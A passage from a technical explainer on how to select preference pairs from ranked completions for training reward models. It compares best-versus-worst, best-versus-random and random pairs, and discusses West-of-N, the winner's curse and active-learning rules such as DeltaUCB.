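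Keeping only adjacent pairs fails the condition with three or more items, because first place is never paired with third. Keeping best-versus-worst pairs also fails, but best-versus-random pairs satisfy the condition on average, because each lower item is equally likely to become the rejected completion. In the example, a comes first with probability 4/7 and b with probability 2/7. Whichever comes first has an even chance of being paired with the other, which gives the correct odds of two to one.

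Under the rule, pairing the best completion with all the others is consistent, but pairing the worst with all the others is not. This difference comes from the assumption that labellers rank from the top down. If they instead repeatedly removed the worst remaining completion, with the same kind of choice probabilities, the rule would be reversed.

Ties cause a further difficulty because they make a ranking a partial ordering. Khetan and Oh point out that taking all the pairs from a partial ordering can give an inconsistent estimate, even though it is safe for a complete ranking. If a labeller names only the worst of three items and leaves the other two tied, the available pairs are those in the "worst with every other item" row of the table, and the estimate is 0.732. In a partial ordering, a usable winner must be a separator, an item that is clearly above or clearly below each other item.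 Nine completions in three tied groups of three have no separators, so none of the 27 pairs left after InstructGPT-style removal of ties would qualify. Khetan and Oh assume that the pattern of ties is fixed in advance, but labellers tie completions that seem similar to them, so the size of the bias in real data could be quite different.

Developers usually accept the weaknesses of pairs to save computing time. For partial orderings, the exact loss can require summing over a huge number of possible rankings. If each labeller reveals only which item came pth, there are (p − 1)! ways to arrange the items above it. Khetan and Oh reduce the work by using only consistent pairs, and they derive how much weight the pairs from each separator should get. A complete ranking avoids this problem because its exact loss has only N − 1 terms and needs the same N rewards as the grouped loss for InstructGPT.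 Developers who have complete rankings could therefore use the exact loss with almost no extra computation, although near-duplicate completions are a reason to prefer pairs.

### Three pair sets compared in RoleRM

Ding and colleagues compared three of these selections when they trained RoleRM, their reward model for role play. They used rankings of five completions from about 35,000 conversations to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Bradley–Terry loss, and kept the hyperparameters the same for every pair set.

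The "best/worst" set pairs the best completion with each of the other four and the worst with the remaining three, giving seven pairs rather than a single best-versus-worst pair.

| Set | Pairs from a ranking of five | Training pairs reported | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4 | about 140,000 | did not converge reliably |
| Best/worst | 7 | about 220,000 | early gain, then oscillation |
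| All pairs | 10 | about 290,000 | steady rise for two epochs, slight decline in the third |

Ding and colleagues plot the accuracy of each set as a training curve but do not print the values. Best/worst pairs and all pairs both beat neighbours. They do not say which of these two did better, although they describe all pairs as slower and more stable. The often-quoted accuracy of 88.3% is for the final RoleRM, which they trained on cleaned rankings together with several public datasets, so it is not a result for any of the three sets.

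They attribute the neighbour set's failure to weak and inconsistent gradients. They argue that the reward model could not combine comparisons between adjacent completions, which are close in quality, into a coherent overall order, and that this often led to contradictions between distant ranks. They suspect that the model trained on the best/worst set overfitted to a small number of clear-cut pairs, and that annotation noise may explain the late decline with all pairs.

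The gradients at the start of training support part of this explanation. Suppose all five rewards are equal and the program averages the loss over the pairs. With neighbour pairs, the second, third and fourth completions each win one comparison and lose one, so the pushes on their rewards cancel. The best completion gets a push of +0.125 and the worst gets −0.125. The best/worst set pushes these two by +0.286 and −0.286, and the middle three still get nothing. Using all pairs gives +0.2, +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, so only this set separates the middle ranks from the start. Neighbour pairs begin with the weakest signal and, if annotators confuse similar completions more often, the noisiest labels. An optimiser that rescales gradients could make up for the weak signal but not for the noise.

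The bias in the Plackett–Luce example is a less likely cause because it compresses the differences between rewards without changing their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. The annotators also did not rank from the top down, since their instructions were to identify the best and worst completions first and then sort the others through pairwise comparisons. The guidelines give detailed criteria for the best and the worst, such as advancing the plot or forgetting the assigned character, but nothing comparable for the middle ranks, so the annotators probably placed the extremes more reliably than the rest.

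The experiment put neighbours at a disadvantage. The neighbour set had half as many pairs as the full set, so at the same batch size the reward model received half as many updates per epoch. Ding and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers of pairs or updates. Their benchmark also favours training on clear differences, because it keeps a test pair only if the chosen completion is better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. It therefore does little to measure whether a reward model has learned fine distinctions.

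The pair counts are also hard to reconcile with the design. If each of the 35,000 conversations contributed one full ranking, the three sets should contain 140,000, 245,000 and 350,000 pairs, but only the neighbour count matches. Dropping ties would not explain the mismatch, since it would remove neighbour pairs as well.

To test whether cleaner labels would help, Ding and colleagues next filtered out uncertain samples using majority votes and a second check, then retrained on the best/worst and full sets. Accuracy rose and training became more stable with both. The reward model learned faster on the cleaned full set, and its accuracy no longer declined in later epochs, while accuracy on the cleaned best/worst set still fluctuated somewhat around its peak. This fits their suspicion that noise caused the earlier decline, and suggests that the middle pairs are useful if their labels are good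 enough.

They then returned to the uncertain samples. Even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five completions, so several experts together rechecked only the best and worst in each group and discarded the cases they could not decide. Adding the verified samples to the cleaned full set improved accuracy again. A developer with a limited budget for checking could likewise keep all pairs from the rankings that annotators agree on and have experts check only the best and worst completions in the rest. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on only the best-versus-worst pair from each ranking.

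## What changes when the pair is the best and the worst of N?

The label on a best-versus-worst pair is usually right, because the two completions tend to differ widely in quality. But a completion can also rank first or last in a pool because its score is wrong, and a larger pool contains more wrongly scored completions.

### How wide the gap becomes

Suppose that the quality of a language model's completions for one prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer makes no mistakes. Two random completions then differ by 2/√π, or 1.13, on average. For larger pools, the calculation starts from the expected quality of the best completion, for which Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral:

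E(best of N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at quality x, and Φ(x) is the probability that another completion falls below x. Any of the N completions can be the best, and the other N − 1 must all fall below it. The integral is 1.03 for four completions and 1.77 for sixteen. By symmetry, the worst completion is on average as far below the mean as the best is above it, so the expected gap between them is twice the integral, or 2.06 for four completions and 3.53 for sixteen. Engineers use the same numbers to estimate the variability of a production process from small samples, and Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists them for samples of up to 50.

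The best-versus-random gap follows from the same integral. The qualities of all N completions sum to zero in expectation, so if the best has an expected quality of m, the others average −m/(N − 1). The expected gap is therefore m × N/(N − 1), or 1.37 for four completions and 1.88 for sixteen. It grows more slowly than the best-versus-worst gap because only the chosen completion becomes more extreme as N increases.

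Each increase in pool size widens the gap between the best and worst completions by less. Going from four completions to sixteen widens it by 1.47, and going from sixteen to 64 adds another 1.16. If quality has an upper and a lower limit, the gap soon stops growing. For example, when a language model solves a maths problem correctly half the time, a pool of four contains both a right and a wrong answer in 87.5% of cases and a pool of sixteen almost always does, so sampling more than sixteen adds little.

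### How often the label is right

A simple model with an imperfect scorer can illustrate how selection affects labelling mistakes. Its figures are not measurements. Each score is the completion's quality plus a normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of quality and of each other.

For a random pair, the label is right with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in quality. Quality accounts for half the variance of the scores, so ρ is 1/√2 and the probability is exactly 75%.

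On average, half of a high score is luck, so a completion's expected quality is half its score. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the average gap between the best and worst scores in a pool of four is √2 × 2.06, or 2.91, and the average true gap is half that, 1.46. In a pool with exactly this score gap, the true gap varies around 1.46 with a standard deviation of 1, and the label is right 93% of the time. But the score gap varies between pools with a standard deviation of 1.24, which is the 0.88 for the range of four standard normal draws (Minitab) multiplied by √2. Pools with narrow gaps bring the average accuracy down to 89%.

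| Rule | N | Average gap, perfect scorer | Average true gap, noisy scorer | Correct labels, noisy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 75% |
| Best-versus-random | 4 | 1.37 | 0.97 | 79% |
| Best-versus-random | 16 | 1.88 | 1.33 | 86% |
| Best-versus-random | 64 | 2.38 | 1.68 | 91% |
| Best-versus-worst | 4 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 89% |
| Best-versus-worst | 16 | 3.53 | 2.50 | 98–99% |
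| Best-versus-worst | 64 | 4.69 | 3.31 | 99.9% |

Pairing the best of four completions with the worst gives cleaner labels than pairing the best of sixteen with a random one, because a random completion is often nearly as good as the best. The advantage depends on how accurate the scorer is. If the scorer's error is twice as large as the spread in quality among completions, the label is right in about 65% of random pairs, 76% of best-versus-worst pairs at N = 4 and 89% at N = 16.

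The noise level in the table is plausible. The preference model that Pace and colleagues used to score summaries agreed with 72.5% of held-out human labels. Some of those labels were wrong, so the model's true accuracy was probably somewhat higher.

An error shared by all the scores for a prompt cancels in every comparison. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate this shared error from the errors of individual candidates. They studied language models that write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the one that does best on a small set of test questions. In their model, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate is its measured advantage multiplied by

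s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the candidates' individual errors. With s = e, half the measured advantage is real, as in the illustration.

Hu and Tang checked this ratio against scores on separate questions. The formula was off by 0.064 on average, and it overstated the scores' reliability when the true differences had heavy tails, meaning a few candidates were far from the rest. When they selected on only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage was real, depending on the setting. Heavy tails could have a similar effect on completions. If most completions are about equally good and a few are disastrous, those few account for most of the spread in quality, so a scorer that gives them low scores seems reliable even if it cannot rank the others. This affects best-versus-worst pairs less than best-of-N selection, because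 a disastrous completion in the pool usually becomes the rejected one.

### The West-of-N algorithm

Pace and colleagues named their method West-of-N, a contraction of "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". It is a form of self-training, in which one model labels new data for another. The procedure has five steps, the fourth of which is optional:

1. Train a base preference model on existing preference pairs. In the main experiments, these were half of the human-labelled pairs in a dataset. The base model reads two completions together and outputs which is better.
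2. Take prompts without labels and sample N on-policy completions for each. Pace and colleagues usually sampled 64.
3. Find the best and worst completions with a knockout tournament. The base model first judges 32 random pairs. The winners then play each other until one is left, and so do the losers.
4. Discard pairs in which the base model has little confidence, or pairs whose completions are improbable under the language model. The thresholds are quantiles chosen by their results on validation data.
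5. Train a new reward model on equal parts of the original pairs and the new ones.

The base model compares two completions directly because such models can be more accurate than ones that score each completion separately. Separate scores force the preferences to be transitive, a constraint that direct comparison avoids. The final reward model still has to give each completion a single score because reinforcement learning needs one.

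For 64 completions, the tournament takes 94 comparisons instead of the 2,016 needed to judge every pair. The algorithm is defined to use the pair in which the base model is most confident, but a knockout tournament can miss that pair. The best completion has to win six rounds. If the base model judged each of those rounds correctly with an independent probability of 0.9, that completion would win all six only 53% of the time. This matters less than it may seem, because the label is still right as long as the eventual winner is better than the eventual loser.

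The two filters affect the base model's mistakes differently. Filtering by confidence removes close calls, but it uses the same model that chose the pairs, so a mistake that the base model makes with great confidence passes easily. Filtering by likelihood removes unusual completions, including some that the base model may judge poorly. Pace and colleagues introduced the likelihood filter for a different reason, to keep the training pairs close to the language model's normal output. They report gains from both filters.

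### The theorem and its proof

Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem about its labels. Suppose the base model's estimate of the probability that one completion is preferred to another is within ε of the true probability for every possible pair. Then the West-of-N label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N goes to infinity.

The proof compares the selected pair with an arbitrary other pair:

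- The base model is at least as confident in the selected pair as in the other one, because the algorithm picks the pair with the highest P.
- For the selected pair, P* is at least P − ε.
- For the other pair, P is at least P* − ε.

Together, these steps show that P* for the selected pair is at most 2ε below the highest P* of any pair. The proof then sets this highest value to 1, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε.

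That last step assumes that some completion is preferred to another with certainty, or at least that some pairs come arbitrarily close. But the Bradley–Terry model never gives a probability of 1 for a finite difference in reward. Suppose that the best and worst answers a language model can give about thunder have true rewards of 1.2 and −0.9. Then the better one is preferred with probability σ(2.1), or 0.89. With ε = 0.05, the steps above guarantee only 0.79 instead of 0.90. If the language model's completions for a prompt are all about equally good, the highest P* may be barely above a half, and no amount of sampling will produce a reliable pair.

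The result looks better if a label counts as right whenever it matches the majority preference (P* above 0.5), which is how Pace and colleagues assume the base data are labelled. In the thunder example, the label matches the majority as long as 0.89 − 2ε is above 0.5, so an ε of up to about 0.19 is harmless. Under this definition, the theorem requires only one pair with a clear winner and a base model that is never very wrong.

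The difficult requirement is that the base model's error never exceed ε, so ε has to cover its worst mistake on any pair. If people prefer one completion with probability 0.1 and the base model predicts 0.9, ε is at least 0.8 and 1 − 2ε is negative, which guarantees nothing. An accuracy of 72.5% on held-out pairs does not help estimate ε, because accuracy is an average over pairs.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large N has to be. For a finite pool, the same proof works if the algorithm actually finds the most confident pair. It shows that P* for that pair is at least the highest P* in the pool minus twice the largest error in the pool. The highest P* and the largest error both tend to grow with N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a pair with an obvious winner but also more likely to contain a completion that the base model badly misjudges.

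### When selection finds the scorer's mistakes

Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimising against a model can systematically exploit its prediction errors, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a straight-line model of a treatment's effect is accurate overall and its data come from randomly assigned treatments. The model still recommends the most extreme treatment. The predicted benefit of that treatment is entirely illusory because the data are sparse at the extreme.

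A scorer can have the same weakness. Suppose that one completion in a hundred has a flaw that makes it the worst in its pool but earns it the top score. In random pairs, the flaw causes a wrong label about 2% of the time, so the scorer looks excellent. Under best-versus-worst, the label is wrong whenever the pool contains a flawed completion, which happens in 4% of pools of four, 15% of pools of sixteen and 47% of pools of 64. Larger pools therefore make labels less reliable, even though this scorer is far more accurate on random pairs than the one in the earlier illustration (98% against 75%). Larger pools helped that scorer because its extreme errors were rare and unrelated to quality.

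Selection can also exploit a scorer's errors without producing many wrong labels. Suppose the error in the earlier illustration comes from a consistent bias toward a feature unrelated to quality, such as length or a confident tone. If the feature is tone, then quality and tone contribute equally to the score. At N = 16, the chosen completion is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the rejected one and 2.5 standard deviations more confident. The label is right in 98 to 99% of pairs, but the chosen completion is the more confident one just as often.

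Best-versus-worst pairs make it hard for a reward model to learn whether quality or tone matters, because the two usually favour the same completion. They favour different completions in half of all random pairs, but in only 22% of best-versus-worst pairs at N = 4 and under 3% at N = 16. Labelling random pairs with the same scorer would not remove its bias towards the tone, since the bias would affect those labels too, so the correction has to come from another source. In West-of-N, that source can be the original human-labelled pairs, which make up half of the training data, if they are varied enough to show that tone does not matter.

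### Pools of up to 64 completions, and larger ones

Pace and colleagues warn that picking the best and worst of a large pool could "hack" the base preference model, which might reverse the benefits of larger pools. They saw no such reversal up to N = 64. For summaries, the accuracy of the labels, as judged by GPT-4, and the trained reward model's gains both kept rising with N. At the larger pool sizes, GPT-4's judgments matched the West-of-N labels more often than they matched high-confidence human labels.

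This is good evidence against common flaws like the one-in-a-hundred example, unless GPT-4 has the same flaws. It is weaker evidence about rare flaws. A flaw that occurs in one completion in 10,000 would appear in only 0.6% of pools of 64, too few to noticeably affect the curve. Label accuracy should also rise if the base model has a consistent bias toward an irrelevant feature. The reward model's own gains are more reassuring, although a judge with the same bias would overstate them.

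Pace and colleagues found that the selected completions became less probable under the language model as N grew, which suggests that larger pools lead to more unusual text. Even at N = 64, though, these completions were far more probable than those in the human-labelled data, most of which came from other models. The base model had learned from that data, so its 72.5% accuracy does not directly measure how well it judged the completions in the pools.

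The reward-model experiments of Pukdee and colleagues cannot settle the question because they used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to select the best and worst completions and to label the test pairs. If Skywork-Reward-V2 had a weakness, a reward model that learned the weakness would have scored higher on the test.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 completions per prompt from four language models and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. They then used DPO to train each language model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring completions. Results did not improve steadily as the pool grew from five completions to 200. They fluctuated for one model, declined for two, and improved slightly before declining for the fourth.

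With 400 completions per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following. Other researchers had reported 48.2% with five completions per prompt. The two results come from different implementations, so part of the difference may not be due to the number of completions.

This decline looks like the reversal that Pace and colleagues had expected, but it seems to come mainly from the rejected completions rather than from overrated winners. When Xiao and colleagues still chose the best of all 400 completions but paired it with the worst of only five, the win rate rose to 49.1%. In the normal model, taking the worst of five instead of the worst of all N narrows the expected score gap at N = 200 from about 5.5 standard deviations to 3.9.

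The worst of several hundred completions may be too easy to reject. Xiao and colleagues found that best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six pair sets they compared, but not the best language model, and they suspect overfitting. If so, the model could learn little from the pairs even if every label were right. They did not check the labels independently, so the scorer may have made mistakes at the bottom of the pool. They also did not train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model might respond differently, because DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected text.

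A developer who worries about the scorer's mistakes can have a second scorer check the selected pairs, but this helps only if the two scorers make different mistakes. Hu and Tang tried something similar with their self-written instructions. When they scored the starting and current versions on 64 questions not used in the selection, the average exaggeration disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points. Such a check is therefore better for estimating a whole dataset's error rate than for finding its bad pairs. Hu and Tang also tested a rule that selected a candidate on half of the questions and kept it only if it won on the other half too. Over complete runs, this rule did no better than keeping whichever candidate scored highest.

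## Does best-versus-worst train a better reward model than random pairs?

Best-versus-worst pairs beat random pairs in two experiments that trained reward models on each. Pace and colleagues ran the first in 2024, adding new pairs to human-labelled ones. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues ran the second in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), with a language model as the only judge. Another 2026 paper seems to contradict these results, reporting that random selection is hard to beat. Much of the conflict arises because researchers use "random" for three different baselines.

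### What "random" refers to

So far, a random pair has meant two completions drawn without regard to quality and then labelled. Comparing random pairs with best-versus-worst pairs shows what a larger pool of completions adds.

In best-versus-random pairs, the chosen completion is always the best one, and only the rejected completion is picked at random. In the thunder example, every best-versus-random pair therefore includes A, while a random pair can be B–C or C–D.

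"Random" has another meaning in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples to have labelled. In this setting the pairs already exist, and the baseline sends a random selection of them to the labeller. If each prompt has only two completions, random selection affects which prompts are labelled but not which completions are paired. A result about random selection therefore does not directly show what happens when a scorer has already ranked a pool of completions.

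### The West-of-N experiments

Pace and colleagues used three public datasets. Reddit TL;DR contains 129,000 posts with human-written summaries and 64,000 pairs of model-written summaries that people compared. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has 170,000 pairs of chatbot replies, about 70% judged for helpfulness and 30% for harmlessness. UltraFeedback supplied 64,000 prompts, with one best-versus-random pair for each.

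The language model and the reward model were both versions of T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) for the Reddit and Anthropic data, and versions of Gemma 2B for UltraFeedback. The researchers sampled pools of 64 completions for prompts in the half of the data that the base model had not trained on, then mixed old and new pairs equally, as described earlier.

They compared the pairing rules on the Reddit summaries:

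| Training pairs | Pair accuracy | Pair accuracy, high-confidence labels | Win rate, best-of-64 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human-labelled pairs | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus random pairs | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The accuracies are for held-out human-labelled pairs. The win rates come from the preference model that Pace and colleagues trained as an independent judge. Random pairs made the reward model slightly worse on every measure. Best-versus-worst pairs improved all three measures and cut the picks' loss rate by about a third, from 14.8% to 9.6%.

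Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts. If every prompt counts as a plain win or loss, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Best-versus-worst leads random pairs by 5.4 points, too large a gap to attribute to the choice of test prompts. Its 3.4-point lead over best-versus-random is probably real too. The 1.8-point difference between best-versus-random and the original data could easily be chance. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, which the comparison doesn't report.

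Random pairs probably failed because the base model's labels on them mostly repeated what the new reward model could already learn from the human-labelled pairs, and added the base model's mistakes. Both models trained on those human-labelled pairs. Best-versus-worst labels also come from the base model, but they are correct more often than its labels are on average.

Part of the gain may also come from passing on the base model's advantage of comparing two summaries directly, since the reward model exactly matched the base model's pair accuracy of 72.5% after training on best-versus-worst pairs. But random pairs labelled by the base model could have passed on this advantage too, and they did not help.

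The comparison also favours best-versus-worst because it gives each rule the same share of new pairs, even though a best-versus-worst pair takes 64 completions and a random pair takes two. Pace and colleagues do not specify whether they filtered the best-versus-worst pairs in this comparison by confidence, which would have further reduced labelling errors.

### Why best-versus-random lowered accuracy but raised the win rate

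Adding best-versus-random pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy by 1.4 points but raised the win rate of the completions it picked by 1.8 points. The two results can differ because only the win-rate test used on-policy completions. That doesn't explain the gain in win rate, though, because random pairs were also on-policy and left the win rate unchanged.

The difference may come from which comparisons the reward model trains on. To pick the best of 64 summaries, it has to score an excellent summary above many ordinary ones. Every best-versus-random pair contains that comparison. Two random summaries are usually both ordinary, so they give the reward model little information about the best ones.

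Label errors do not explain the loss of accuracy. The scorer is more likely to label a best-versus-random pair correctly than a random pair, yet best-versus-random lowered accuracy more. The reward model may have learned more about the best summaries and less about the rest. In human-labelled pairs, both summaries are often mediocre, and the reward model still has to rank them. However, the two rules differ by only 0.7 points, which may be due to chance.

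Pace and colleagues found a similar split when they repeated the whole procedure. In each round, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, sampled new completions from it, and used the latest reward model to find the best and worst. Half of the pairs were still human-labelled. Further rounds reduced the gain in accuracy on human-labelled pairs but significantly improved the picks. The reward model was adapting to the improved language model's completions, which the held-out pairs did not contain.

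### More human labels or more synthetic pairs

The researchers had set aside half of the human-labelled data, so they could also test what those labels would have added. They trained one reward model on all the human-labelled pairs and another on half of them plus best-versus-worst pairs for the remaining prompts. The synthetic pairs gave a similar or greater improvement. Pace and colleagues reported that doubling the human data raised pair accuracy by about one point, while adding best-versus-worst pairs raised it by up to 2.3 points. They also used each reward model to train a language model to write summaries. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from the language model trained with the best-versus-worst reward model.

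This does not mean that a model labels summaries better than people do, because the two sets also differ in how the pairs were chosen and which models wrote the summaries. Pace and colleagues think the last difference matters most, because extra human labels on other models' summaries improve the reward model mainly on summaries that the language model rarely writes. Human labels for on-policy pairs might have produced a larger gain than either set.

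Making the synthetic pairs took a lot of computation instead of labelling. If each of the roughly 32,000 remaining pairs supplied one prompt, the researchers sampled about two million summaries, and the base model made about three million comparisons, at 94 per tournament.

Across six sets of base data, best-versus-worst helped more where the base model was more accurate. The base model correctly ranked 72.5% of held-out pairs of summaries, 71.4% of pairs judged for harmlessness, and 66.9% of pairs judged for helpfulness. Best-versus-worst still helped on UltraFeedback, where the original pairs were chosen by best-versus-random using GPT-4's ratings.

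Pace and colleagues also compared West-of-N with two other ways of making synthetic pairs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large language model labels pairs of existing completions. In reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), a language model writes one completion after being told, for example, to be coherent, and another after being told to be incoherent. The first becomes the chosen completion, so nobody has to judge the pair. West-of-N gave larger gains than either method when added to the same human-labelled data. RLAIF scored well when GPT-4 was the judge, but the researchers suggest that this may partly reflect a bias in the evaluation.

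With two completions per prompt, the synthetic pairs made the reward model worse. The gains described earlier appeared only with larger pools, so a developer who tries the method with a very small pool may wrongly conclude that synthetic pairs do not work.

The models in these experiments are weak by 2026 standards, and their summaries were at most 128 tokens (word fragments) long. A better scorer makes fewer mistakes on random pairs, which should shrink the advantage of best-versus-worst pairs.

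### A comparison with a stronger judge

Melikidze and colleagues tested this with newer models. They had 30 language models from 12 families each complete every UltraFeedback prompt. A large language model rated each completion from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the completion in each pair with the higher average was chosen. For each set of pairs, they trained a reward model from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and tested it on RewardBench 2. Separately, they trained Tulu 3 on the pairs with DPO and averaged its results on four benchmarks.

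| Pairing rule | Completions judged per prompt | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | Average gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.568 | +0.046 |
| Best of four versus random | 4 | 0.577 | +0.036 |
| Best versus worst of 30 | 30 | 0.608 | +0.111 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.629 | +0.120 |

Before training on any pairs, the model scored 0.290. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant, based on their measurements of random variation. Best-versus-worst beats random pairs by 0.040 and best-versus-random by 0.031. The difference between random pairs and best-versus-random is 0.009, which is below the threshold, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

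Random pairs gave 87% of the improvement from best-versus-worst pairs, whereas in West-of-N they were slightly harmful. The judge was probably one reason, since a large language model can label even fairly similar completions with some reliability. The random pairs here were also the reward model's only source of preferences, so it learned a lot even from imperfect labels. In West-of-N, the reward model already had human-labelled pairs and needed something better than its base model's judgments.

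Best-versus-worst had a much larger advantage with DPO, where its average gain was 2.4 times that of random pairs. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2 (+0.289 against +0.077) and the factual benchmark TruthfulQA (+0.150 against +0.056). On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, best-versus-worst made the language model slightly worse (−0.016), while random pairs improved it (+0.028).

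Another pairing rule shows that DPO results are an unsafe guide to how reward models will perform. The rule always took the chosen completion from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from the Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. These pairs gave the highest average gain with DPO (+0.137), but the reward model trained on them scored 0.390, far below the one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. A reward model can presumably fit such pairs by learning to recognise the larger model's style.

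Pukdee and colleagues compared best-versus-worst with best-versus-random for reward models, and found a lead for best-versus-worst only when there were few pairs.

### Choosing a pair before seeing its label

DeltaUCB, in the last row of the table, is an active-learning rule. A separate reward model estimates the reward of each of the 30 completions and how uncertain each estimate is. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference that is still plausible:

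(estimate of A + uncertainty of A) − (estimate of B − uncertainty of B)

Suppose three completions have estimated rewards of 1.0 ± 0.2, 0.7 ± 0.8 and −0.5 ± 0.1. The largest plausible difference is 1.2 − (−0.6) = 1.8 between the first and third, and 1.5 − (−0.6) = 2.1 between the second and third, so DeltaUCB picks the second and third. The judge then labels this pair, and the reward model trains on that label before it helps choose pairs for the next batch of prompts.

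DeltaUCB thus looks for something like the best and worst completions without having the judge rate all 30. It beat the actual best-versus-worst pairs by 0.021 on RewardBench 2, barely more than the threshold for significance. The saving is in judging only, since the 30 completions still have to exist. (In the experiment, the researchers had in fact computed all the judge's ratings in advance, so that they could compare many rules.)

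Not every active rule beat random pairs. Two older rules, designed to find the best completion with few comparisons, gave reward models that scored 0.514 and 0.520. These rules often paired two strong completions, which left the reward models little contrast to learn from.

When the label comes from outside, as in DeltaUCB, the best pair to choose can be quite different from the best pair for West-of-N, where the same scorer both scores the pool and supplies the label. If that scorer cannot distinguish two summaries, its label is a guess, which the new reward model then learns. A human labeller can decide which of the two is better and so correct the scorer.

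With a noisy scorer like the one in the earlier illustration, paying someone to check best-versus-worst pairs is mostly a waste. That scorer orders 98 to 99% of these pairs correctly with pools of sixteen, so a person who never errs would overturn only one or two labels in 100. Each answer would add about 0.1 bits of information to the scorer's label. On random pairs, the person would overturn 25 labels in 100, and each answer would add about 0.8 bits.

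### Random selection with human labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, developed a rule for choosing pairs to send to people. It starts with an estimate of the reward difference in each pair and a margin of error. If the whole range of plausible differences lies above or below zero, the reward model already knows which completion is better, however wide the range is. The rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

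margin of error − |estimated difference|

If one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6, a rule based only on uncertainty would select the first pair for labeling. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the first pair −0.5 and the second 0.4, so it selects the second, the only one where the sign of the difference is still in doubt.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels in an extreme case with d unrelated pairs, all easy except one, whose true difference is a small number ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly, as random selection would, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it stops labelling the easy pairs. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-margin rule needs 10,000 labels and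 theirs needs 200.

For a realistic test, Zhao and Jun used the human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. A frozen Gemma 2 2B turned each completion into a list of numbers, and they trained only a linear reward head on those numbers. Each rule selected pairs for labelling in batches of 50, with random selection as one of five baselines. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with a new train-test split. Their rule consistently had the highest pair accuracy, though they plot the accuracies without giving values.

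They also used each reward head to pick the best of eight completions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. Their rule beat all five baselines under both scoring models and at all three labelling budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its lead was largest over selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and requests a label for the first pair whose label looks uncertain enough. The reward head trained on randomly selected pairs therefore picked better completions than the one trained with selective sampling.

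A simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones measured how many pairs each rule could order with confidence. Uncertainty sampling, which always labels the pair closest to a tie, did much worse than the other methods, including random selection. Its labels went to the hard pairs, which were all alike in the features that made them hard, so they provided too little information about everything else.

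*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also argues for a balance. It recommends covering a wide range of completions and comparing those with moderate differences in reward. Its method selects pairs using Fisher information, which measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters. The paper reports better results than other selection methods on several models and datasets.

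A simple case shows why moderate differences can be best. Suppose completions differ in a single feature, and the reward model must learn its weight. The relative precision gained from one Bradley–Terry label is then proportional to Δ² × p × (1 − p), where Δ is the true reward difference and p is the probability that the better completion wins. This value is 0.06 for a difference of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 for a difference of about 2.4, where the better completion wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 for a difference of 6. It is low for close pairs because they differ too little in the feature, and for very wide pairs because the outcome is almost certain in advance.

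DeltaUCB adds the estimated difference to the uncertainty, while Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts it. Each rule beat random choices in its own paper's experiments, but neither paper tests the other's rule. The tasks differed enough for both results to hold. DeltaUCB had to take one pair from every prompt but could choose among completions by 30 models, and choosing a pair with a wide gap helps avoid unreliable labels. Zhao and Jun could skip whole prompts but could not change the pairs, and they trained a small linear head, which needs few examples of an obvious difference.

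### Random selection in online DPO

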